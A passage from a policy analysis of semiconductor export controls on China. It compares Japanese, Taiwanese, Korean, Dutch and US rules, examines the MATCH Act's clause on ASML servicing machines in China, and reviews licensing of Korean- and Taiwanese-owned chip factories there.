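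Japan's rules took effect on 23 July 2023. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) added 11 kinds of deposition tool, four lithography items, three kinds each of cleaning and etching tool, one annealing tool and one inspection tool. METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), which doesn't mention China, explains that the ministry wanted to supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement and had considered other countries' recent controls on chipmaking tools.

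Japan requires a licence to export the items to any destination, but the kind of licence varies. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reports that exporters can use a simplified procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, while sales to China need METI's individual permission. However, Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang (2023) note in *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that METI can also grant a "specific bulk license" for China, which covers repeated sales to one established customer.

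Japan's controls on immersion lithography were at first stricter than the Dutch ones. Nakagawa and colleagues, working from the draft rules, describe a Japanese entry with the same 45 nm resolution test as the Dutch list but no overlay test. On that wording, Nikon has needed a Japanese licence to export any immersion machine since July 2023. ASML did not need a Dutch licence for the NXT:1980i until September 2024.

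Japan has extended its controls several times since. In May 2025 it added very low-temperature coolers and certain silicon and germanium materials, which METI's *「外国為替令及び輸出貿易管理令の一部を改正する政令」が閣議決定されました* (2025) lists. In October 2025 it widened its controls on unlisted goods. METI's *「外国為替令等の一部を改正する政令」が閣議決定されました* (2025) describes a licence requirement for certain general-purpose goods that might help develop conventional weapons. METI can now also require a licence for a sale to a trusted country if it suspects the goods will be sent on elsewhere.

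Japan's rewritten entry for processors followed in February 2026 and covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025), which sets out the revision, includes no changes concerning high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea have largely adopted lists that others wrote. Taiwan's list of "strategic high-tech commodities" follows the EU's, and South Korea's follows the multilateral forums, chiefly Wassenaar for chip goods. Comparing these lists by their headline numbers can be misleading. Wassenaar's lithography entry has the same 45 nm limit as the Dutch and Japanese entries, but it calculates resolution with a factor of 0.35 instead of 0.25. With the higher factor, an immersion machine has a calculated resolution of about 50 nm and needs no licence.

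Taiwan has gone further than the other allies in naming buyers. In June 2025 Taiwan's trade authority put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers, and Taiwanese firms now need a permit to supply them. This probably changed little for advanced chips, since American rules already kept TSMC from making them for Huawei. The listing matters more for the materials and equipment that smaller Taiwanese firms supply.

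Taiwan also limits how quickly TSMC can move its leading processes abroad. Officials have variously said that its foreign factories must stay one or two generations behind those at home. The policy protects Taiwan's position in the industry, and it applies to factories in Arizona as well as in China. South Korea similarly requires approval before firms transfer "national core technologies" abroad, under a law separate from its export controls. Neither policy governs which finished goods a firm may sell to a Chinese customer.

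### The American rule of December 2024

In December 2024, the United States addressed the gaps between these lists by adding two new versions of the foreign direct product rule, which placed more foreign-made tools under American law.

The first rule depends on the destination. Certain advanced tools from the United States already needed a licence for any factory in China, and the rule extended that requirement to the same tools from elsewhere. The second rule depends on the buyer and covers a much wider range of equipment, but applies only to firms with a "Footnote 5" mark on the Entity List. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) reports that BIS added 140 entities to the list that day and gave the mark to 16 entries, nine of them new.

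A single chip can bring a foreign tool under either rule, as it can under the zero threshold for American parts. Without exemptions, the two rules would therefore have covered nearly every relevant tool in the world.

BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain, but not South Korea or Taiwan. Its stated reason is that their governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and "have the authority to control key SME items of concern" (SME stands for semiconductor manufacturing equipment). They didn't have to be using that authority, so the exemption doesn't quite show that their controls are comparable, though they are commonly described that way. The first rule has a separate exemption for any country with "equivalent" controls, meaning that it lists the same item and reviews licence applications in the same way. The 33 countries don't have to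 pass that test to be exempt.

BIS gave no reason for leaving out South Korea and Taiwan. The stated reason for the exemptions doesn't apply to Taiwan, which isn't a member of Wassenaar. South Korea is a member and has an export control law. Washington most likely left it out because Seoul had not adopted controls on chipmaking tools like those of Japan and the Netherlands, and because Washington wanted to keep the exemption as something to offer. That would fit CSIS's description of the exemptions as a reward. It doesn't explain why Iceland is exempt, although Iceland has no toolmakers that could benefit.

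Under the second rule, a Taiwanese company shipping from Taiwan to a Footnote 5 firm needs an American licence for the whole range of tools. A Korean company shipping from South Korea to such a firm needs one only for a middle category of tools, and needs none if South Korea has equivalent controls.

Firms from an exempted country can also lose some of their protection when they ship from another country. Tokyo Electron needs no licence under either rule to ship a tool from Japan. If it shipped from a warehouse in Malaysia, it could need an American licence for the most advanced tools and, when the buyer is a Footnote 5 firm, for the middle class of tools too.

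### Four sales to a Chinese factory

The table shows how these rules apply to four products when the buyer is a Chinese-owned chip factory. It leaves out older American rules on particular buyers, mainly Huawei. Those rules can require a licence in any of these cases.

| Product and origin | Exporting country's licence | American licence |
|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980i scanner, Netherlands | Since 7 September 2024 | November 2023 to September 2024, for advanced factories |
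| Deep-hole etching tool, Japan | Since 23 July 2023 | None |
| Coating tool for DUV lithography, Japan | None | None |
| HBM, South Korea | None specific to HBM | Since 31 December 2024, usually refused |

ASML could sell its NXT:1980i scanner to any Chinese factory until November 2023. The United States then claimed authority over machines of this class going to factories that made advanced chips, however few American parts the machines contained, but exempted those that the exporting country itself controlled. That exemption applied once the Dutch added the class to their control list in September 2024, and ASML said it would now seek licences in The Hague instead of Washington. ASML now also needed a licence to sell the machine to factories making older chips, which could previously buy it freely. The American rule of December 2024 placed the machine in the middle class of tools but exempted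 exports from the Netherlands.

Japanese law would treat a comparable Nikon machine the same way, though its requirement began in July 2023. No firm in the United States, South Korea or Taiwan makes an immersion scanner, but Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers own many and could sell used ones. Under Wassenaar's wording, they would not need a licence from their own governments, but they would still need an American one to sell to a Footnote 5 firm.

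Makers of storage memory need tools that cut deep, narrow holes through insulating layers. Japan's list covers etching tools that can make holes less than 100 nm wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide, if the tools meet some further conditions. Tokyo Electron needs METI's permission to sell such a tool to China, and Lam Research needs BIS's permission to sell an equivalent one, so the Japanese and American lists roughly agree here. A Korean or Taiwanese rival would also need an American licence if the destination rule covers the tool, because neither South Korea nor Taiwan is exempt.

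Japan's list covers coating tools, which spread the light-sensitive layer on the wafer, only if they are designed for EUV. This blocks few current sales because China has no EUV machines from ASML. Tokyo Electron doesn't need a licence under that entry to sell a Chinese factory the coating tool that goes with an immersion DUV scanner, even though the scanner needs one.

The lists can diverge when one government adds an entry. In December 2024, BIS added etching tools that make the vertical connections through silicon needed to stack HBM. The entry covers tools that etch to a depth at least ten times the width, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2 percent variation. Nakagawa and colleagues list three etching entries for Japan, none of which mentions this use, though they leave out some of the detailed wording. If Japan's list doesn't cover such a tool, Tokyo Electron could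 ship it from Japan without a licence from either government, while Lam could not ship the same tool from California. The exemption for Japan would then allow the backfilling that the allies had agreed to prevent.

Almost all the restriction on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from the American rule. A stack needs a licence for export to China if its bandwidth in gigabytes per second, divided by its area in square millimetres, is above 2. A typical HBM3 stack moves about 819 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 110 square millimetres, which gives more than 7. BIS says that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit.

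Before the end of 2024, SK Hynix and Samsung could sell HBM to most Chinese buyers. Now they need an American licence even when they ship from South Korea, and BIS presumes it will deny the licence if the buyer is headquartered in China. The exemption for 33 countries wouldn't have helped them, because it covers only chipmaking tools. HBM shipped from Japan or Taiwan needs the same American licence, and the items that the Netherlands and Japan added to their control lists from 2023 to 2025 don't include it. If Washington dropped its rule, allied law would probably do little to stop the sales.

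Under this control, BIS presumes approval for a foreign-owned factory in China. It also treats memory already attached to a processor as part of the processor, so the approval of Nvidia's H20 in August 2025 covered the HBM inside it. A narrower exception applies to slower stacks, below 3.3 on the same measure, that a supplier sends out for packaging. If the packaging plant doesn't belong to an American or allied firm, the supplier must get the finished chips back, count them, and report to BIS any discrepancy of more than 1 percent that it can't explain.

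### Licences and refusals

Governments with identical control lists can still have different licensing practices. BIS recognises this by defining "equivalent" controls to include the same licensing policy. In November 2026 the Dutch government still preferred case-by-case decisions to blanket restrictions, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Case-by-case decisions could lead to the same refusals as an American presumption of denial, or to very few of them.

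American practice also varies. BIS considers applications for sales to Footnote 5 firms case by case if a foreign substitute is available that needs no American licence, unless the firm's Entity List entry sets another policy. An ally that leaves a tool uncontrolled may therefore loosen the American control too.

Governments publish few refusals, and the available licence numbers are hard to interpret. The Dutch government expected 24 applications when its first rule began and about 20 a year after that. For the class that includes the NXT:1980i, it expected nine at first and then five a year. Those numbers are small given that Chinese customers were ordering the machine in large quantities, but one Dutch licence may cover several machines because it runs for a set period and up to a set value. A Japanese bulk licence can cover many sales to the same customer. Refusal counts can understate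 how many sales the controls prevent, because a firm that expects a refusal may never apply, or may withdraw its application after an informal warning.

The most useful records would be licensing files that list the item, buyer, factory, value, conditions and outcome for each application, including those that firms withdrew. The House committee obtained similar records for one toolmaker's applications to supply SMIC. Comparable Dutch and Japanese figures would show whether a presumption of denial and a case-by-case review lead to different results. EU governments already notify one another of refusals, but the United States and Japan are outside that system.

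Licensing files omit sales that need no licence, and they don't show whether a firm shipped what it was licensed to sell. Toolmakers' installation records would fill both gaps, because the maker's engineers have to set up large machines and each machine has a serial number. Customs data are easier to get but much less precise, since a single customs code can cover both restricted and unrestricted scanners. To check whether Japan and the United States apply their etching controls alike, an official could compare what Lam and Tokyo Electron applied to sell to a few Chinese factories with what each installed there.

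## Deciding whether ASML may service machines already in China

A ban on new sales does not affect the lithography machines already in Chinese factories. In December 2026 ASML was still allowed to maintain them, even at factories making advanced chips, where American toolmakers are not allowed to service their own machines. The MATCH Act would give Washington control over this maintenance.

### What servicing involves

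Servicing is constant work, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in the technology newsletter ChinaTalk. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to do preventive maintenance, calibrate the tools and replace parts.

A DUV scanner gets its light from an excimer laser, which an engineer has to replace when it wears out. The new laser usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton of Japan. American export law already covers the parts Cymer ships from its base in California. A Dutch ban on servicing would leave Gigaphoton free to supply lasers unless Japan also acted.

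Calibration keeps a machine's overlay within limits. A machine that has drifted slightly can still print, but it spoils more of the chips that need repeated exposures. Older chip designs need fewer exposures, so they tolerate more drift. Software updates are harder to classify because they may correct a fault or make the machine faster than it was when the customer bought it.

Most of the field engineers are Chinese. ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit them locally, but ASML sends specialists from the Netherlands and elsewhere for some jobs. Subcontractors are also common in the industry.

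Some experts believe that without this support all the tools would be out of action within a year, ChinaTalk reports. For a factory that has prepared, that seems too short. How long it can keep going depends on its stock of each part:

years of cover = parts in stock ÷ (parts used per year − parts available elsewhere per year)

Suppose a factory uses 20 laser modules a year and has 30 in store. With no new supply, the stock lasts 18 months. If a Chinese firm can supply eight a year, it lasts two and a half years, and if the firm can supply 20, it never runs out. The part that runs out first sets the limit, because a scanner with a new laser still cannot run if its wafer stage is broken. Factories can also strip some machines for parts to keep others running, so output would probably decline gradually, beginning with the most advanced chips.

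### How many machines, and what ASML earns from them

Public figures for the number of machines in China differ partly because they cover different groups of machines. IO+ reports that more than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese factories. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, gives a figure of 343 machines used for advanced chipmaking. The Tom's Hardware report cited for this figure counts 270 ASML scanners able to make 7 nm processors.

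People also cite a figure of about 1,400 ASML machines in China, usually without a date or a breakdown by type. It may be roughly right for everything ASML has installed there, including old dry scanners, but it doesn't show how many machines a servicing ban would affect. ASML knows the true number because its engineers install the machines. The Dutch government could ask ASML for a list by model, serial number and factory, and it needs one before it can judge any of the proposals.

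The usual estimate is that ASML earns $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year from servicing in China. That figure is second-hand, but ASML's 2025 results allow a rough check. Machines made up about three-quarters of its €32.7 billion in sales, and China accounted for 33 percent of machine sales, or about €8.1 billion. Total sales to China were €9.5 billion, which leaves about €1.4 billion for servicing and upgrades. Rounding could move that by €0.2 billion either way, so the usual estimate is, if anything, slightly low.

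The €1.4 billion is about 4 percent of ASML's sales. ChinaTalk's figure for allied toolmakers, up to 25 percent of a company's income from servicing in China, is far too high for ASML, which earns roughly that share from servicing and upgrades worldwide. The €1.4 billion also includes revenue from factories making older chips and from foreign-owned factories in China, so a ban limited to advanced Chinese-owned factories would cost ASML only part of it.

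### From American passports to Dutch parts

The United States first restricted who could service the machines, through an October 2022 rule on US persons. Within days, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. Employees of other nationalities could continue, so the machines kept running. In October 2023, the United States exempted Americans at firms from allied countries, which removed most of the rule's effect on ASML.

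In 2024 American officials pressed the Dutch government to end the servicing of some machines. The government instead chose to license spare parts and software updates for restricted machines case by case. In 2025 it also began to require licences for upgrades that make listed scanners faster. It was trying to separate maintenance, which it might permit, from improvement.

However, the Dutch chip rules cover only what leaves the EU, and EU law controls technical assistance only when it is linked to weapons or certain military uses. An engineer who lives in Shanghai and fits a part from a local warehouse is therefore usually outside both sets of rules. The Dutch government can slow the supply of parts and updates, but it would probably need new legal powers to stop the work itself.

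By 2026 members of Congress had lost patience with this arrangement. When Senate Democrats introduced the Senate's version of the MATCH Act, they complained that China could get tools and servicing from allied firms that American firms were forbidden to provide. This is broadly true of advanced factories, but American toolmakers still do some servicing at other factories in China, and Chiu objects to that too.

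### The servicing clause of the MATCH Act

As introduced on 2 April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would have effectively banned servicing at covered factories. Any servicing there would have needed an American licence, and BIS would have followed a policy of denial. Later that month the bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which kept the licence requirement but dropped the policy of denial. The table shows what would happen if the allies failed to match American controls in time.

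| | Introduced, 2 April 2026 | Substitute, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servicing at covered factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no stated policy |
| Servicing key tools elsewhere in China | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no stated policy |
| Allied exports to covered factories | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Existing foreign-owned factories | Generally exempt | Generally exempt |
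| Time for allies to match | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |

The substitute also changed which factories are covered. The first text covered any plant that SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers ChangXin (CXMT) and YMTC had ever owned. The substitute covers Chinese-owned factories that make advanced chips, plants of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC already under American restrictions, and Chinese toolmakers.

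Both texts define servicing broadly, to include remote help, training, troubleshooting and passing on good maintenance practice. Under that definition, a Dutch engineer would need a licence to explain an error message on a video call.

In June Baumgartner offered the measure again as an amendment to the annual defence bill, with the same servicing clause and 240-day deadline (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that negotiators had softened an outright ban on servicing into a requirement for American permission, and gave the allies' deadline as 150 days. The House texts had already made that change to servicing in April, so the negotiators may have kept it, or they may have started from a stricter version. The defence bill appeared on 8 December and included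 a softened MATCH Act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) expected a House vote as early as that week but did not describe the servicing clause.

How much milder a licence requirement would be than a ban depends on the spare parts. For example, if ASML legally sold an NXT:1980i in 2022 to a Chinese-owned factory making advanced chips, a local ASML engineer can clean and recalibrate it today, and ASML can apply in The Hague to send parts. Under the April bill as introduced, BIS would refuse permission for both the servicing and the parts.

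Under the substitute, ASML could ask BIS for a licence to service the machine and might get it. But if the Netherlands had not matched American controls, the bill would separately prohibit exports to that factory of anything American law can be made to cover, including any part with a chip made using American tools, which means nearly all electronic parts. If the Netherlands had matched the controls, its own rules would have to presume denial of licence applications for the same parts. Either way, an engineer could have a licence to repair the scanner but no legal way to import the parts. The substitute does not specify whether a servicing licence would cover them, so BIS would have to decide when it wrote the regulations.

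If the same machine were in a Chinese-owned factory making only older chips, ASML would still need a licence to service it, because the bill treats immersion scanners as a key tool anywhere in China. Freifeld reported for Reuters in April that this countrywide restriction was still in the bill after the first round of cuts. ASML would need no new licence to service the machine in an existing Korean-owned factory.

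An ambiguous phrase in the substitute could undo much of the softening. BIS and the State Department would have to certify to Congress each year that exports to covered factories face a presumption of denial. The next paragraph requires them to certify that applications for servicing licences "are reviewed under the same standard". This could mean that American and allied officials must treat servicing alike, or that servicing must also face a presumption of denial. A Dutch negotiator should ask for a sentence stating which is meant, since ASML's service business in China could depend on it.

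It is also unclear how American law would reach a Dutch company's Chinese employee. The bill suggests "clarifying" General Prohibition 10, an existing American rule against servicing or dealing in goods that one knows were exported illegally. That rule fits poorly with a scanner that ASML sold with all the required licences, so BIS would probably rely on the foreign direct product rule and on ASML's need for American components.

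### Four choices

The Dutch government and ASML both defend letting the company continue servicing the machines under the present Dutch system. The Dutch cabinet holds that the Netherlands must decide for itself what Dutch companies export to China, as IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026) in the Chinese state-run Global Times. Chinese customers can also argue that they bought the machines legally and expected support for as long as they used them. In the view of the bill's sponsors, continued servicing means that an ally's engineers keep factories running that American engineers had to leave.

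Licensing by factory would let ASML service plants that make only older chips, but not those that make advanced ones. This suits the Dutch preference for individual decisions and resembles the softened MATCH Act, except that Washington would have the final say. ASML would keep most of its service customers but would have to account for its parts. SMIC, for example, makes both old and advanced chips and would have a strong reason to move parts between plants. To prevent that, a licence could require ASML to fit each part itself, record the scanner's serial number and take the old part away. Makers of older chips would accept these terms more readily than the advanced factories, which would lose servicing.

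As a compromise, Washington and The Hague could allow only safety repairs, which would help protect factory workers from the toxic gas and high voltages in excimer lasers. But replacing a leaking laser also restores the machine to full production. A workable rule would have to let engineers make a scanner safe without making it productive again, which would give the customer little reason to call them. ASML would be keeping staff and legal liability in China for hardly any revenue. Neither of the April texts contains a safety exception.

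The remaining choice is to stop servicing the machines. Supporters in Congress argue that China cannot build comparable scanners, so it could not replace the ones that fail. They also want equal treatment for American toolmakers. The Dutch government would have to defend a decision that left customers with unusable machines bought from Dutch companies, and ASML would lose customers, perhaps permanently. Chinese customers would call the end of servicing a breach of contract.

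### What a stop would gain

The gain from stopping service is the output China loses from when its factories run short of parts until Chinese firms can service the machines themselves. If parts last 18 months and Chinese firms need three years to catch up, production suffers for 18 months. If parts last two and a half years and the firms need two, stopping service achieves almost nothing. People who disagree about whether it would cripple Chinese chipmaking or fail mostly disagree about how long the parts will last and how long Chinese firms will need.

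China has made uneven progress towards servicing the machines itself. It already has the engineers, and if ASML left, Chinese factories could hire them at higher salaries. Beijing RSLaser could replace some light sources. Unauthorised suppliers also sell parts made from leaked designs, a practice ChinaTalk calls rampant in the industry. Lenses and wafer stages are probably much harder to replace, and one missing part of that kind would stop a scanner. ChinaTalk thinks losing the ASML machines might end Chinese advanced chipmaking for some years, but also that the MATCH Act will not make the factories "screech to a halt". Both could be true if production declines slowly.

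Some of the loss would fall outside China. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that abruptly ending servicing would reduce output at CXMT and YMTC, which rely heavily on ASML's machines, and raise memory prices during a shortage that many expect to last well into the 2030s. American data-centre owners would pay the higher prices too. A ban confined to factories making AI processors would avoid most of this harm, but CXMT also leads China's efforts to make high-bandwidth memory, so Washington would be reluctant to exempt it.

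ASML's servicing provides some useful information, because an engineer who works on a scanner every week can see whether the owner has moved it and how heavily it is used. Outsiders would lose that view if servicing stopped. But governments currently benefit only if ASML passes on what its staff observe, and customers have good reason to forbid this in their contracts. Losing this information is therefore a weak argument for letting servicing continue as it does now, and a stronger one for licences that require ASML to report.

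Dassen expects a servicing cutoff to spur on ASML's future Chinese rivals, while Chiu argues that servicing already speeds their progress. It could do so because Chinese toolmakers have to prove a new scanner on a production line, which is much easier if the foreign tools around it work well. Chiu expected leading Chinese chipmakers to receive a domestic immersion machine by the end of 2026, though not one ready for production. Restrictions on sales already give Chinese toolmakers reason to develop their own machines, so a cutoff would add little incentive. It would do more for the repair and parts firms, whose market ASML now largely fills. IO+ reports that the bill's critics also worry that Chinese chipmakers would take apart, modify and copy the scanners they own. They can do that today, but they gain more from using a working scanner in production than from taking it apart.

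Chinese law also makes it risky for ASML to comply with a foreign ban on servicing. IO+ reports that under decrees China issued in 2026, a foreign firm risks severe penalties if it abandons a contract to obey another country's sanctions. China could enforce the decrees against ASML's offices and staff there. In a contract dispute, ASML might find it easier to defend stopping work if the Dutch government had refused an export licence than if the United States had ordered it to stop, because suppliers often make delivery conditional on a licence from their own government. ASML therefore has a reason to prefer that any restriction come from the Dutch government.

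A government that cares mostly about China's AI chip output in the next two or three years has a fair case for stopping service, provided Japan stops too and the Chinese factories have had little time to prepare. The second condition already looks doubtful, because Congress has debated the clause publicly since April. For a government more worried about China becoming independent of foreign suppliers in the 2030s, licensing service factory by factory is safer. Because a government can carry out the threat to withdraw ASML's engineers only once, licensing keeps that threat available while the engineers stay in the factories.

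### How a servicing control fails

Factories can start stockpiling before the control takes effect, a danger both April texts acknowledge in their rules for extending the deadline. If a factory doubles its orders of parts during a 240-day grace period, it gains an extra 240 days' supply, which would last 400 days if Chinese firms can meet 40 percent of its needs. The clearest sign of stockpiling would be exports of scanner parts to China rising much faster than the number of machines there. Officials should watch exports from Japan and Singapore as well as the Netherlands. They could limit stockpiling by capping each factory's orders at its past rate of use as soon as talks begin.

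Second-hand machines are another source of parts. Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers own many immersion scanners, and one scrapped machine can keep several others running. Customs records may describe a scrapped scanner as used equipment or scrap and show a destination outside China, so serial numbers are a more reliable way to track it. If ASML recorded every resale, investigators could start with any scanner that disappeared from its records in a particular country.

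Servicing by third-party engineers leaves less evidence. If many employees resigned from ASML's Chinese offices and a few local service companies then started hiring, that would suggest the same people were doing their old work for a new employer. Former staff may also keep manuals and diagnostic software. ASML could withdraw passwords and software keys, but a determined customer would probably find ways around some of them.

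Output at the restricted factories is the most important test. Steady output in the first year proves little, because stockpiled parts could explain it. If production of advanced chips is still steady after the parts should have run out, the control has failed, whatever the customs records show. A fall in output could have other causes, such as weak demand or a shortage of some other material. Comparing the restricted factories with foreign-owned ones in China, which would still have ASML's engineers, would help separate these causes. Because poor overlay spoils chips long before it stops a machine, the comparison should use the share of working chips per wafer as well as the number of wafers.

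## Exempting Korean and Taiwanese factories in China

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan own four large advanced chip factories in China, all of which need American machines and spare parts. Controls on chipmaking in China therefore also restrict these allied firms unless Washington exempts them.

| Factory | Product | Share of the owner's output |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND (storage memory) | 30–40% of its NAND |
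| SK Hynix, Wuxi | DRAM (working memory) | about 40% of its DRAM |
| SK Hynix, Dalian | NAND | about 20% of its NAND |
| TSMC, Nanjing | Logic chips, 16 nm and older | about 3% of its capacity |

TrendForce estimated Samsung's share at 30–35 percent in 2025, while *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진* (권, 2026) puts it at about 40 percent. The SK Hynix shares are press estimates from about 2023 and may be out of date. Taiwan's economics ministry gave the Nanjing figure in September 2025.

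TSMC could lose its Nanjing factory with little effect on its business. Samsung has roughly a third of the world's NAND flash memory market, and its Xi'an factory alone makes something like an eighth of the world's supply.

The Korean plants rely heavily on etching tools from Applied Materials and Lam Research, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026). Each new generation of NAND has more layers to etch through, so it needs better tools. A factory that can't import them can keep making its current chips for a while, but it ends up paying more per gigabyte than rivals that fit more storage on each wafer.

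### From temporary waivers to open-ended status

The American rules of October 2022 covered all four factories. BIS offered foreign owners case-by-case review, but even that could have interrupted production, because a large factory constantly orders tools and parts. Within days the firms obtained authorisations to keep importing for one year.

In October 2023 BIS gave the Korean firms a more durable exemption, with no expiry date, by widening their status as validated end users (VEUs). Suppliers can ship to a VEU factory without a licence for each shipment. The scheme dates from 2007, and SK Hynix's Wuxi factory received the status in 2010 and Samsung's Xi'an factory in 2013 (Federal Register, 2023). The 2023 change allowed Xi'an to import any item covered by US export law that it needed to develop or make NAND, and Wuxi any it needed for DRAM, except EUV equipment. It also lifted the restrictions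 on Americans helping these factories. TSMC's Nanjing factory received VEU status in 2024.

The EUV exception matters most at Wuxi, because the newest kinds of DRAM need EUV for some layers. Korean newspapers reported in early 2024 that SK Hynix planned to send partly finished wafers to South Korea for the EUV steps and then bring them back.

### Withdrawal and the licences for 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 29 August 2025 that it would end the Korean factories' status on 31 December. Its *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) objects that no US-owned factory in China had the same privilege. That argument is rather weak for memory chips, because Intel had just finished selling its Dalian plant to SK Hynix. BIS said it would license what the factories needed to keep operating, but did not intend to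 license extra capacity or technology upgrades. TSMC also lost its status on 31 December, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

*South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout* (Jie, 2025) reported that Korean firms feared disruption to production. The legal notice, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), estimated that the change would produce 1,000 extra licence applications a year and 495 hours of paperwork, or about half an hour per application. This estimate includes the time to fill in the form but not the wait for a decision.

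Washington then moved to annual approval. Business Recorder (2025) reported the Korean firms' licences for 2026 on 30 December, the day before their old status ended. TSMC confirmed its own licence two days later in a statement to Reuters that LexisNexis reproduces.

In early December 2026, there was still no public decision on 2027. The previous decision also came late, so the delay was not necessarily a bad sign. However, chipmaking tools take months to build and install, so the factories had to order equipment for 2027 without knowing whether they would be allowed to import it.

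The licences for 2026 seem more generous than the policy BIS announced, because both Korean firms are upgrading their factories in China. 凤凰网's *消息称三星、SK海力士升级中国工厂，生产更先进闪存芯片* (2026), a Chinese account of Reuters' reporting, describes Samsung's plan to move Xi'an from chips with about 200 layers to chips with 286. Samsung aims to make 5,000 wafers a month of the new chips in December 2026 and 40,000 a month one year later. SK Hynix wants to move Dalian from 192 layers to 240 or more, and reportedly has permission for up to 240.

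Reuters could not establish how much of the equipment Washington had licensed. Some of it may already have been in China. Samsung and SK Hynix invested 1.5 trillion won (about $1 billion) in their Chinese factories in 2025, according to TechNode (2026). That was the last year they could import American tools under the old status.

Samsung says the Xi'an upgrade complies with US rules and adds no capacity. It presumably measures capacity in wafers. If nothing else changes, a wafer with 240 layers holds 25 percent more data than one with 192, so a rule that bans expansion but permits upgrades still lets the factories make more memory.

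Washington has been stricter about equipping new factory space. SK Hynix asked to install equipment in an empty part of its Dalian site called Mod B. 이 (2026) reported in *美 상무부, SK하이닉스 中 다롄 공장 증설용 장비 허가 보류…뉴욕 투자에도 영향* that the Commerce Department was holding the application in November without formally refusing it.

### Open-ended status, annual approval or refusal

An annual licence makes long investments risky even if the owner expects renewal. Suppose a production line takes five years to pay for itself, and the owner puts the chance of renewal at 90 percent each year. The first licence covers the first year, so the line needs four renewals in a row, and the chance of that is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. With a 97 percent chance of each renewal, it rises to about 89 percent. These figures somewhat overstate the risk of losing the investment, because a line with parts in stock can keep running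 for a while after its licence lapses.

Reuters' sources say Samsung and SK Hynix doubted that Washington would keep allowing American tools, even while both had open-ended VEU status. According to the sources, this led them to start testing etching tools from AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker, around mid-2024. Both firms deny testing AMEC tools for use in China. If the sources are right, the firms' doubts were reasonable, since the status ended about 18 months later. Restoring it now would reassure them less than granting it did in 2023.

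So far the annual system hasn't stopped Samsung and SK Hynix from improving their existing plants in China. In August, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that both companies were raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027. An upgrade is easier to justify than a new line because the building and most of the machines are already there.

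The Dalian expansion had a worse outcome. SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to invest about $45 billion in two NAND plants at Marcy, in New York State. SK Hynix wanted extra production at Dalian to help pay for the plants, and Solidigm made building them conditional on Washington's approval of the tools for Dalian. Washington never approved them, and Solidigm has dropped the New York plan, according to Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026).

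One of Reuters' sources also blamed a weakening NAND market, so the missing licence was probably not the only cause. Delay alone could still do much of the damage. Wang (2026), in *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*, pointed to a year-end deadline for a US tax incentive. The federal credit for chip factories covers 35 percent of qualifying investment, but only if construction begins before the end of 2026. If officials leave an application unanswered past such a deadline, they have in effect refused it without having to justify the decision.

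Annual approval lets Washington bargain again every December, which open-ended status did not. In this case Washington had an unusually good offer but did not get a factory in New York. Supporters of strict controls can answer that stopping the expansion was worth it because it kept new NAND capacity out of China, where Beijing might one day take it over.

Refusing licences altogether would use up that bargaining power. The factories would age, and their owners would have to close them, refit them with Chinese tools or sell them. A sale to a Chinese chipmaker would probably be the worst result for Washington, because the buyer would get a working factory full of American equipment. Refusal would also raise memory prices for American customers.

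YMTC, China's main NAND maker, has already gained ground. The research firm Omdia, in figures that 凤凰网 reports, gives these shares of the Chinese NAND market:

| | 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| YMTC | 28% | 38.5% |
| Samsung | 36% | 33.5% |
| SK Hynix | 20% | 17% |

Reuters attributes part of the shift to regulatory obstacles since 2022, but licensing does not explain all of it. YMTC gained 10.5 points while the Korean firms lost only 5.5 between them, so almost half of its gain came from other suppliers. YMTC has also improved its chips, so Chinese customers would have bought more from it even without the licensing system. It mostly makes 160-layer and 232-layer NAND, and produces a 294-layer type in small volumes.

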